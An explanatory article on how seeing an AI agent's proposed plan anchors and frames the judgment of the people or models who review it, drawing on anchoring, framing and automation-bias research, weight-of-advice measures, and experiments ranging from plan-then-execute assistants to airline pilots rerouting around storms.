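# How Seeing an AI's Plan Shapes the Judgment of Its Reviewers

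## Plans, framing and the ways of reviewing them

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a bank's payment system. Many agents write a plan and ask for approval before they act. A plan is a proposed course of action, including its goal, its steps and any reasons given for them. A reviewer is a person or AI system that approves, rejects, edits or ranks a plan that someone else wrote. Research in psychology and human factors, the study of how people operate machines, suggests that reviewers tend to judge a plan within the goal, options and criteria it sets out. As a result, they may approve something they would never have proposed, or overlook a better course of action that the plan leaves out.

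In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks and an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now long out of date. In one banking task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars, then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The assistant wrote a plan with two main steps. Step 1 logged in to the account. Step 2, headed "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", listed both trades as sub-steps, each with its own lines for gathering details and confirming success. The plan reads well, but the software turned each main step into exactly one action, a rule the researchers had explained in a tutorial, so the assistant bought the euros and never sold the dollars. To get both trades, the user needed to split step 2 in two.

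In the two groups that could not edit the plan, 89% and 80% of participants said they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that could edit it, only 10% and 13% ended up with both trades done. These figures are limited because no group judged the task without seeing a plan. Some participants may simply have forgotten the tutorial.

A plan's framing is whatever the plan fixes before the review starts. This short plan restates the goal, turning two orders into one job. It sets the criteria for success by counting a trade as done once the bank confirms it, with no mention of exchange rates or fees. It offers only one option, although both trades turn dollars into euros and a user might have preferred to combine them in one order. It also creates a default, which is what happens if the reviewer changes nothing. One participant wrote of the planning stage, "I mostly left the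 default plans (they looked fine)". Wording and layout matter too, since numbered sub-steps and repeated lines about confirming success make the plan look thorough. An agent can also give reasons for its steps, though this one gave none.

The criteria in a plan are the easiest part for reviewers to miss. In another task set by He and colleagues, the user asked for a repair to a Sony television at six the next evening. The assistant's plan searched for authorised Sony repairers and picked the nearest. The user had mentioned neither authorisation nor distance. A reviewer who checks only that the assistant found the nearest authorised shop is judging the plan by its own criteria, even though they may have cared about price instead.

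### Anchoring and the framing effect

Anchoring occurs when a value or proposal that someone has already seen pulls their judgment towards it more than its information justifies. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65. The wheel carried no information about the United Nations, so the whole difference was error, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce it.

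Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment. They argued that people start from the number in front of them, move in the right direction and stop too soon. They supported this with an experiment in which nobody supplied an anchor. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, so the ascending order led to lower estimates because its early products are smaller.

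Another explanation, which psychologists call selective accessibility, attributes the error to memory. When people consider whether the true value might equal the anchor, they recall evidence that fits it, then base their later estimate on that lopsided sample. Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different remedies. More effort might help if people adjust too little, whereas people who recall the wrong evidence need a reason to think of evidence on the other side. A reviewer who reads that the nearest repairer is the right one will easily think of the advantages of a short trip, but thinking more about those advantages won't bring the repairer's price to mind.

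A plan usually works only if every step works. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people anchor on the chance that a single step succeeds and adjust too little for the number of steps. Ten independent steps that each have a 95% chance of success have only about a 60% chance of all succeeding. A reviewer who judges each step likely to work can therefore be too confident in the whole plan.

The framing effect is a change in preference caused by describing the same facts differently. In the best-known example from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes to combat a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option.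 Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although the programmes were the same. Tversky and Kahneman saw similar reversals among university faculty and physicians.

A less famous problem in the same paper bears more directly on plans, because it concerns how an author divides a decision into parts. The respondents faced two choices at once:

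- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices, one between a sure gain and a gamble, and the other between a sure loss and a gamble. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, and only 3% did the opposite. Yet the opposite pair is better at the same odds. It gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, while the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. When another group saw these totals, all 86 people chose the better pair. Someone who approves a plan step by step is in the first group's position. Each step can look sensible even though the combination is worse than an alternative whose total the reviewer never worked out.

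Tversky and Kahneman used the term "decision frame" for a decision-maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a choice. They held that the frame depends partly on the formulation of the problem and partly on the decision-maker's habits and norms. A plan's author controls only the formulation, so a reviewer with firm views may frame the same choice differently.

### Automation bias

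Automation bias is the use of a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence and one's own checking. It requires a machine, unlike anchoring, which works whatever the source of the anchor, even a spun wheel. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes the formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

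The definition covers two errors. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the machine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both in a test of software that warns about dangerous prescriptions. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed more prescribing errors than people who had no software. When it raised a false alert, some participants acted on it. The currency plan looks like a case of omission because the assistant did not warn that a trade would go missing, and most participants did not check for a missing trade.

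A single plan can trigger all of these biases. Suppose an agent proposes to move a company's customer database, writing that the move needs two hours of downtime, will keep 98% of the records intact and has passed a compatibility check. The two hours can anchor the reviewer's own estimate of the downtime. Keeping 98% of the records sounds better than losing 2%, though the two are equivalent, which is a framing effect. Skipping the compatibility check because the agent reports having run one is automation bias. An experimenter could separate these effects by varying the number, the description and the source of the check one at a time. In ordinary work the reviewer encounters them together, and the approval doesn't show which of them produced it.

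The framing of a plan also covers more than the framing effect, which strictly requires two descriptions of the same facts. If a plan leaves out the cheaper repairer, the reviewer sees different facts, and better wording would not fix the omission.

### Formats and arrangements of review

An agent's developers decide what a reviewer can do with its plan. The simplest format lets the reviewer accept or reject the plan, a second lets the reviewer edit it, and a third asks the reviewer to choose from a list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines the first two. According to *permission modes*, a page of Anthropic's documentation, the user can approve the plan and let the agent proceed with an automated check on its actions, approve it and review each edit by hand, or send the agent back to keep planning. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a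 similar feature, in which the agent explores the code and drafts a plan for approval before it edits anything.

Editing a plan gives the reviewer more control than approving or rejecting it, but the reviewer still starts from the agent's draft. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants with editing tools deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Their edits slightly improved the faulty currency plan but made the good plans worse on average. Choosing from a list did not guarantee a good result either. For a trip to Japan, the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the user's request. Only about 22% of participants who could step in and correct it got the right result, compared with 3 to 6% when the assistant continued alone.

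What the reviewer sees, and when, is a separate matter from what the reviewer can do. Three arrangements differ on this point:

- In open review, the reviewer sees the plan, its author and its reasons from the start. Both of the coding tools above work this way.
- In blinded review, the reviewer judges the plan with its author, its reasons or the recommendation hidden. The television owner might see several repairers without learning which one the assistant favoured.
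- In own-plan-first review, the reviewer writes down a plan or an answer before seeing the proposed one, then compares the two. The television owner might write "cheapest shop that can come at six", and would then notice that the assistant had gone by distance.

Blinded review can remove the pull of a recommendation, but if the list includes only authorised repairers, hiding which one the assistant recommended doesn't add the missing ones. Anchoring research offers a plausible reason for own-plan-first review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. But making a plan first takes time, which the user hoped to save by asking an agent. A reviewer's own plan can also act as an anchor, as the partial calculations did for the students who multiplied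 a few numbers and stopped too soon.

### Why approval carries so much weight

A reviewer's approval is often the safeguard on what an AI system does. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, which, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, includes staying alert to automation bias. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints among the forms of oversight for agents, and would let developers relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. If developers count past approvals as evidence of reliability, a reviewer who approves plans too easily also weakens the checks on later ones.

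Some evidence suggests that people take plans more seriously than other requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. We can't tell from the rejection rate, however, whether users reject the right plans, and a user who sends a plan back for changes to one step may still have accepted its goal and criteria. Approving a plan also matters more than it used to, because a user who then starts auto mode hands the routine review of actions to another AI model. AI reviewers have weaknesses of their own. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of eight models marked a text lower when its record included a low earlier score.

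Approving a plan has limits even when the reviewer is unbiased. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, observes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a low-level action. Data from He and colleagues support this. The assistant had a high-quality plan in 717 cases but still produced a wrong result in 235 of them, about a third, often because it filled in a wrong detail such as a date or an account.

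A good plan can reassure reviewers about the work that follows it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, about how they supervise coding agents. Several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and judged the finished code partly by how good the plan had looked. The sample is too small to show how common this habit is.

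## When following a plan is a bias, and how the influence is measured

A plan from an AI agent usually carries some information, unlike the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. The agent may have compared forty repairers when the reviewer knows only two, so a reviewer who moves towards its plan may be right to do so. To tell anchoring from reasonable trust, a researcher has to know how far the reviewer's judgment moved and how far it should have moved.

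### The weight of advice

Weight of advice measures how far someone moved. It applies when a person makes an estimate, sees advice and then makes a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a reviewer expects a job to take 40 hours, the agent's plan gives 60, and the reviewer settles on 56. The reviewer has moved 16 of the 20 hours toward the plan's figure, so the weight of advice is 0.8. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and a negative weight means they moved away from it. The measure is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice.

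As a benchmark for rational use, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite a weight of 0.5 for well-meant advice that is independent of the person's own estimate. They add that people typically move only about 30% of the way. But 0.5 is the best weight only if the reviewer and the adviser are equally accurate. Suppose that both are right on average and that their errors are independent. If the final estimate puts a weight w on the advice and 1 − w on the reviewer's own figure, its error variance (the average squared error) is

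(1 − w)² × reviewer's variance + w² × AI's variance

This is smallest when

w = reviewer's variance / (reviewer's variance + AI's variance)

The less reliable reviewers are, the more weight they should give the advice. If the reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 10 hours and the AI's have one of 5, the variances are 100 and 25, and the best weight for the AI's estimate is 100/125, or 0.8. The reviewer who moved from 40 to 56 therefore showed no bias. Their final estimates would have a typical error of about 4.5 hours, slightly better than the AI alone. A reviewer who moved halfway would have a typical error of 5.6 hours, worse than the AI alone, and one who moved the usual 30% would have a typical error of 7.2 hours.

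The best weight depends heavily on whether the reviewer's and the AI's errors are independent. If both relied on the same supplier's quote, they will tend to be wrong together. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises the best weight to 1, so the reviewer's own estimate adds nothing. People seem to handle this badly. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, who found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and didn't account for the overlap with their own information.

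The best weight to give a recommendation also changes from case to case. A reviewer who knows that the recommended repairer closed last week should ignore the recommendation, however good the agent usually is. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people instead apply much the same weight every time, whether or not they have valuable information that the algorithm lacks.

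Some parts of a plan can also deserve more weight than others. An agent may know far more than the reviewer about how long a job takes, but far less about whether the reviewer prefers a cheap repair or a nearby one.

### Following an adviser that is supposed to be right

A researcher who doesn't know how good the advice is, or how good people believe it to be, can easily mistake trust for anchoring, as a dispute over one experiment shows. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained 47 online workers to predict whether a student would pass a class, using facts such as past failures and weekly study time. The workers then judged 36 new cases while seeing an AI's predictions. The researchers had said that the AI was 85% accurate and had picked the training cases to match. But the predictions shown in the new cases were only 58.3% accurate, partly because the researchers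 had reversed eight correct ones.

The reversed predictions covered cases that the workers knew enough to get right. Workers disagreed with these predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds, so the false acceptance rate (the share of bad proposals that a reviewer approves) fell from 52% to 33%. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that extra time helps people adjust away from an anchor, but the evidence for the trend is fairly weak. They estimated that disagreement rose by about 1 percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

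The second experiment had 479 participants and a group that worked without the AI. This time the researchers withheld three useful facts from the AI but showed them to the participants. The AI alone was 60% accurate and unaided participants were 61.9% accurate, so neither was clearly better. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, unaided participants were right 61.8% of the time. Participants who had the same 25 seconds but saw the AI's prediction were right only 37.5% of the time. Another group, which also saw that the AI's confidence was low, was right 43.8% of the time.

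Collins (2025) objects in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that this isn't anchoring bias. The participants had good reason to think that the AI was 85% accurate, because the researchers had said so and the training cases confirmed it. Following such advice will sometimes lead to a wrong answer, but the only way to avoid this completely is to ignore the advice, which would be unreasonable.

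A simple calculation supports Collins. Suppose a worker's own reading of a case favours a pass by 3 to 1, the AI independently predicts a fail, and passes and fails are otherwise equally likely. The researchers said the AI was 85% accurate. At that accuracy, its prediction favours a fail by 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, so the combined odds favour a fail by nearly 2 to 1 and the worker should side with the AI. But the predictions the researchers showed were only 58.3% accurate. At that accuracy, the AI's prediction favours a fail by only 1.4 to 1, and the worker should stick with the pass.

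Rastogi and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to define anchoring. In their model, an anchored person gives the AI's prediction more weight than its accuracy warrants, for example by treating it as 30-to-1 evidence for the AI's answer. But they measured only how often people agreed with the AI. Agreement rises with both anchoring and justified trust, so it can't distinguish between them.

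The effect of time fits both accounts. People disagreed more when they had 25 seconds than when they had 10, although the stated accuracy was the same, so trust in that figure can't by itself explain the difference. But someone with 10 seconds also forms a weaker opinion of their own, which they should give up more easily. The practical problem for an organisation that relies on human approval is much the same either way, because hurried reviewers who have heard an inflated accuracy figure will approve more bad proposals.

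Collins also notices that whatever made people follow wrong advice less often made them follow right advice less often too. In the second experiment, the four groups with AI help had almost identical accuracy, between 61% and 61.9%. This is why researchers now distinguish how much people rely on AI from how well they judge when to rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task. The comparison separates what people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from what they lose by failing to recognize when to follow it.

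*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of cases. Participants accepted roughly 72% of its correct advice and 61% of its incorrect advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. Richer displays changed how often they followed the AI without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Even with the best display, they responded correctly to the advice in only 66.9% of cases, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by accepting all of it.

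Collins thinks this is the more common failure, and that people usually give good statistical advice too little weight. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. That is a fair reason not to treat every approval as a bias, but it doesn't make approval safe, because a reviewer who accepts every plan catches no bad ones.

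### Experts with advice, and experts with meaningless numbers

Online workers have little experience of grading students, but Rosbach and colleagues tested professionals. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen, which gave 560 pairs of estimates. The researchers then fitted a regression that treats the second estimate as a weighted sum of the expert's first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's estimate (weight 0.44).

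Rosbach and colleagues interpret the 0.44 as moderate anchoring. That figure alone doesn't establish a bias, since it is slightly below the 0.5 benchmark they cite. The experts' average error also fell with the AI's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. They could partly tell good advice from bad, giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 in the 297 cases where it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 in the 234 where it was farther away.

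Still, giving the worse estimate a weight of 0.30 caused some errors. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for one kind of DNA test, so the researchers checked which side of that threshold each estimate fell on. In 38 of the 560 cases, about 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side followed the AI to the wrong side. The AI's advice corrected an expert in only 29 cases. An AI can evidently reduce the average error while causing slightly more errors than it corrects at the threshold where a decision changes.

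The main weakness of the experiment is that no group repeated the task without the AI, so part of the 0.44 may come from experts changing their answers on a second look. Suppose an expert first answers 40%, the AI's answer is 60% and the correct answer is 55%. On a second unaided look, the expert might well notice more and answer 50%. The formula would then give a weight of advice of 0.5, even though the expert never saw the advice.

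Time pressure raised the weight experts gave the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure strengthens anchoring, but it also makes people less accurate, and less accurate people should give more weight to advice. Without the AI, a 10-second countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. If the AI were exactly as accurate as the unhurried experts, and all errors were independent, that loss of accuracy would raise the best weight from 0.50 to about 0.56, which is about the same size as the experts' actual shift.

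The measured weight also depends on how researchers calculate it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, a fitted model gives a weight of 0.55 on one AI's advice. The ratio of movement to distance gives 0.41 for the same AI, after the researchers dropped small gaps and cut off extreme values. A difference of this size between two experiments may therefore come entirely from the method rather than the people.

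Numbers that carry no information give a cleaner test of bias. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices*, sent family physicians in Iowa a description of a woman who might have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Half of the physicians first said whether the chance was above or below 1%, and the other half whether it was above or below 90%. Their own estimates then averaged 23% in the 1% group and 53% in the 90% group. Leading the physicians to expect a patient group to review their answers had no effect on the gap.

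Yet the two groups chose equally aggressive treatment, even though physicians who gave higher estimates tended to treat more aggressively. In a similar test, HIV patients judged the risk to a partner after a condom broke. Their estimates averaged 43% after the low anchor and 64% after the high one, but the action they recommended didn't detectably change. Brewer and colleagues suggest that an anchor also changes how high an estimate feels. After someone has thought about 90%, an estimate of 50% feels low, which would offset the effect of the higher number on the choice. They concede that an unmeasured trait, such as a tendency to worry, could explain part of the pattern instead.

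The measure of treatment was also coarse. It had only three levels for physicians, and 112 of the 174 physicians in the analysis fell in the middle one, ordering tests, so the study could have missed a small effect on treatment.

A plan may shift a reviewer's estimate without changing what they approve. If an agent writes that a task has a 90% chance of success, the reviewer may become more optimistic and still make the same decision. But a plan also proposes an action, which the anchors in this experiment did not. Researchers have to measure approvals directly to find out whether a plan changes them.

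### Measuring the influence of a whole plan

Researchers can calculate weight of advice only from numbers, and most plans aren't numerical. An investment portfolio is an intermediate case because it has many parts, but each is a percentage. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 employees in South Korea divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each employee then saw one of two AI-written portfolios, chosen at random, and could revise their own. The aggressive portfolio put 30% into one very risky product, while the conservative one put 5% there.

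To compare the results, the researchers drew a line from the conservative portfolio, at 0, to the aggressive one, at 1, and calculated where each participant's portfolio p fell along it:

position = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|²

Here A and C are the aggressive and conservative portfolios, each a list of eleven percentages, one for each product. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. On average, the two groups' final portfolios were 0.37 apart on this line, so about 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into people's choices. Adding a short explanation to the portfolio had no detectable effect.

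Using two opposed recommendations solves the problem with the pathology experiment, because any change people would have made on a second look should appear equally in both groups and cancel out. The 37% figure measures influence rather than bias, since neither portfolio was the correct answer. But it shows that the amount of risk people took with their pensions depended partly on which AI model happened to advise them.

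When a plan consists of steps rather than percentages, an experimenter can seed some bad plans among the good ones, as Rastogi and colleagues did with predictions. A seeded plan might contain a wrong date, a missing step or a needlessly poor route. The false acceptance rate is the share of seeded plans that the reviewer accepts. The experimenter must also record how many good plans the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejects everything would have a false acceptance rate of zero. Seeded plans have to be rare enough that reviewers don't start to distrust every plan, which is why Rastogi and colleagues reversed only eight predictions. This method tests only for the kinds of flaw that the experimenter thought to include.

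Counting the alternatives that reviewers explore can show whether a plan narrows their search, which approval rates miss. In the television example, an experimenter could record how many repairers the owner looks up with and without the agent's plan, and how many of those are outside the authorised shops that the agent considered. A lower count with the plan is a problem when the reviewer would have preferred an option they never looked at. Otherwise, it may just mean that the plan saved them from searching, as a good plan should.

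Opposed plans work here as well. The obvious experiment is to compare people who see a plan with people who don't, but this can badly understate a plan's influence. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, demonstrated the problem with AI agents on simulated customer-service tasks. In each task the agent could usefully look up two pieces of information, A and B, in either order. One plan put A first, an otherwise identical plan put B first, and in a third condition the agent had no plan. On 96 retail tasks, the model gpt-5.6-luna chose A this often:

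| What the agent received | Share of runs that chose A |
|---|---|
| Plan with A first | 90.89% |
| No plan | 84.90% |
| Plan with B first | 0.26% |

Without a plan, the agent chose A in 84.90% of runs, so an A-first plan could raise that share by at most 15.10 percentage points. Removing the A-first plan lowered the share by only 5.99 points, but this doesn't show that plans have little influence, because replacing it with the B-first plan lowered the share by 90.63 points. That larger drop is the sum of the 5.99 points and the 84.64-point difference between having no plan and having the B-first plan.

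The default can depend on something as trivial as the order of a list. In a separate set of 20 retail tasks, Li and colleagues reversed the order in which the customer's purchases appeared. Without a plan, the share of runs that chose A, which had originally been listed first, fell from 96.7% to zero. The effect of removing the A-first plan therefore rose from 3.3 points to 100, while the effect of swapping the plans was 100 points in both orders.

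Li and colleagues measured agents carrying out plans, not reviewers judging them, so applying the method to reviewers is an inference. The agents were supposed to follow each plan, which they received as an instruction from the application's developer. A reviewer has to question the plan, so the effect of a swap should be much smaller, perhaps closer to the 37% among pension savers. The logic of the comparison still applies to reviewers. For example, if most people would pick the nearest repairer anyway, a plan that recommends the nearest will seem to have no influence on them. An experimenter would have to show other people a plan that recommends the cheapest and see how many choose it.

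Even a large effect can be harmless. When Li and colleagues let the agents finish a smaller set of retail tasks, gpt-5.6-luna succeeded in 80.0% of runs without a plan, 77.8% with the A-first plan and 75.6% with the B-first plan, differences too small to distinguish from chance. To test whether plans mislead reviewers, an experimenter needs pairs of plans in which one is worse by the reviewer's own standards, recorded before the reviewer sees either plan.

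## How a suggested plan changes the search for alternatives

The most direct test of how a suggested plan affects a reviewer comes from *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994). The researchers asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms with a computer's help, to find out whether a suggestion would change which alternatives the pilots looked at and how they judged them. In one case, the computer suggested a route that the researchers knew to be poor.

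A flight plan sets an aircraft's altitudes and its route through a series of named points called navigational fixes. Crews often change the plan in the air because storms don't develop as forecast. A wide detour around a storm is safer but usually burns more fuel, while a tighter one may be rough for the passengers.

The pilots worked with a map that could show the current weather or a forecast for one hour ahead. They could compare up to four routes, and for each one the program calculated the best altitudes, the arrival time and the fuel left on landing. All the pilots had these displays, but they had different ways of getting a new route:

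- The sketching group drew routes by clicking on each fix in turn.
- The constraints group could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation, then ask the program for the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic group had both of these tools, but each case opened with a route that the program had already picked to avoid all forecast turbulence and precipitation.

The pilots in the automatic group were therefore doing an open review. Their instructions said that they could accept the original plan, accept the computer's route or develop their own.

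Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each tool. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers had a record of their reasoning as well as their choices.

### Drawing a route and doubting the forecast

In the first case, a solid line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots decided to pass north of it, but by different routes. The program's route turned back towards the destination early and passed close to the storm. Nine of the ten pilots in the constraints group and nine of the ten in the automatic group chose it. Only two in the sketching group did, while six stayed farther north. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.004).

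Layton and colleagues traced the difference to a single navigation fix, labelled DPR on the map. Pilots drawing a route had to choose it one leg at a time. At DPR they could turn south towards the destination or continue along the northern side of the storm. To decide, they had to zoom in, and the closer view showed the southern leg running near the forecast storm. That prompted some pilots to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

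Pilots who had the program find a route never faced that decision. Of the 20 in the other two groups, 18 looked at the whole route on the national map and concluded it was fine. Only half of the automatic group displayed the airways between fixes, while everyone in the sketching group did.

Theories of anchoring explain this kind of effect by how far people adjust from a starting point, or by what they recall. A simpler explanation for the pilots' behaviour is that a finished route spared them a small decision that would have led them to look at the relevant map. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues argue that the suggestion affected both how pilots generated options and how they evaluated them. These two stages are hard to separate at DPR, because pilots discovered the problem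 with the southern leg while generating a route.

The researchers made a similar oversight. They had predicted that pilots given an automatic suggestion would think less about forecast uncertainty, but they hadn't noticed that this applied to the first case. They admit that they had "unintentionally mimicked" the automatic group's behaviour.

None of this did any harm in the first case, because the program's route and the more cautious ones were all reasonable. Working by hand had a drawback for the sketching group, since it led two of the pilots to leave the original route later than they should have, which wasted fuel.

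### A poor route between two storms

The third case was a flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas. Thunderstorms covered a wide area, and one on the flight path reached 43,000 feet, 10,000 feet higher than the plane could climb. The program suggested a route to the east that ran between two severe storms and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. The program treated forecasts as fact, so it accepted any route on which the forecast showed no turbulence or precipitation. But summer thunderstorms in Texas are known to be volatile, and these two could have grown together around the plane.

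There was a better route to the west, but the program's default limits ruled it out. The program would suggest a western route if a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation. To see one, pilots in the automatic group had to relax those limits or draw the route themselves.

One pilot in the sketching group chose the eastern route, compared with three in the constraints group and four in the automatic group. The recordings show that several of the pilots in the automatic group who chose it first noted the suggested eastern route, then made a western one. The forecast for the western route showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight, so they rejected it. They saw no other plausible route and went back to the suggestion. They gave no sign of having considered what would happen to the eastern route if the forecast was wrong.

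One of these pilots, A9, rejected his western route because of turbulence up to 29,000 feet. After the experiment, he said he preferred that route to the one he had chosen. A pilot in the constraints group also found moderate turbulence on a western route, but he raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it. He chose the western route even though the program had shown him the eastern route first.

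Layton and colleagues blame the habit of rejecting a plan on a single criterion without comparing it with the alternatives as a whole. The choice of criterion also matters. The instructions told the automatic group that the program had searched for a route with no turbulence or precipitation. When these pilots rejected the western route for its turbulence, they were judging it by a criterion the program had used to pick the eastern one. The eastern route was bound to do better on that criterion. Its real weakness was that it would become dangerous if the storms moved or grew, which the program didn't account for. However, the suggestion may not be why these pilots considered turbulence, because pilots in the other groups also checked for it.

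Smith and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", but this means four pilots out of ten instead of one out of ten. If the tool had no effect, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 30% of the time. Layton and colleagues describe the design as able to induce 40% of pilots to select a poor plan, although 10% selected it without any suggestion. The route choices in the first case are much stronger statistical evidence that the tools changed behaviour, and the recordings from the third case show how such a change can lead to a bad decision.

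### Why the researchers reject "overreliance"

Layton and colleagues consider overreliance on the computer a shallow explanation for the automatic group's behavior. Pilots who trusted the computer blindly would have accepted its route, but most of the group looked for alternatives. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group worked out routes in more than one direction, such as north and south of a storm.

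| Case | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Portland to Northbrook | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3: Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4: Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |

In the first case, the two groups with computer-made routes explored alternatives less than the sketching group. In the third, the automatic group explored the most. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance (p < 0.01 and p < 0.022), but the differences in the other two cases could easily be. Over all four cases, the sketching group explored alternatives 23 times and the automatic group 22 times, so a suggestion didn't consistently narrow the search. Part of the increase in the third case may come from how exploration was counted. A pilot who already had an eastern route on the screen needed only one western route to count as having looked in both directions,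 while a sketching pilot had to draw two routes.

The constraints group explored least, only 13 times. These pilots often had an idea of what they wanted before they asked the program for a route, and one remarked that the result "looks like about what I would have in mind". Apparently, a reviewer can stop searching because a plan matches what they expected, even if they didn't see the plan at the start.

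Counting the alternatives that reviewers explore can miss some of a plan's influence. The automatic group in the third case would do well on that measure, yet four of its ten pilots chose the poor route. Those four had looked at another option but held it to a stricter standard than the suggestion.

Layton and colleagues' second reason for rejecting overreliance as the explanation is that one pilot, S6, made the same mistake in the sketching group, where he had no suggestion to rely on. He chose each leg by picking whichever of the next few fixes was farthest from the nearest storm, and these local choices led him east until he was heading between the two severe storms. He also planned the early part of the flight from the forecast map, which showed storms south of Pueblo, Colorado, that weren't there yet. He never went back to compare the eastern and western routes. Like A9, he said afterwards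 that the western route was better.

The label also does little to help a designer. If the only diagnosis is that pilots trust the program too much, the obvious remedy is to warn them to trust it less. But they wouldn't have learned from that warning to zoom in at DPR, or to ask how fast the two Texan storms might grow. A designer could find changes to make by identifying which decisions the tool removes and which evidence people would have looked at while making those decisions.

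The argument is convincing against blind acceptance but less so against automation bias, because the pilots who chose the eastern route checked the alternative but seem not to have checked the suggestion for its main weakness. Layton and colleagues themselves conclude that pilots who received a suggestion in the first and third cases reasoned less about the forecast's uncertainty, or not at all. In that sense the pilots relied on the program too much, and the researchers' account explains how.

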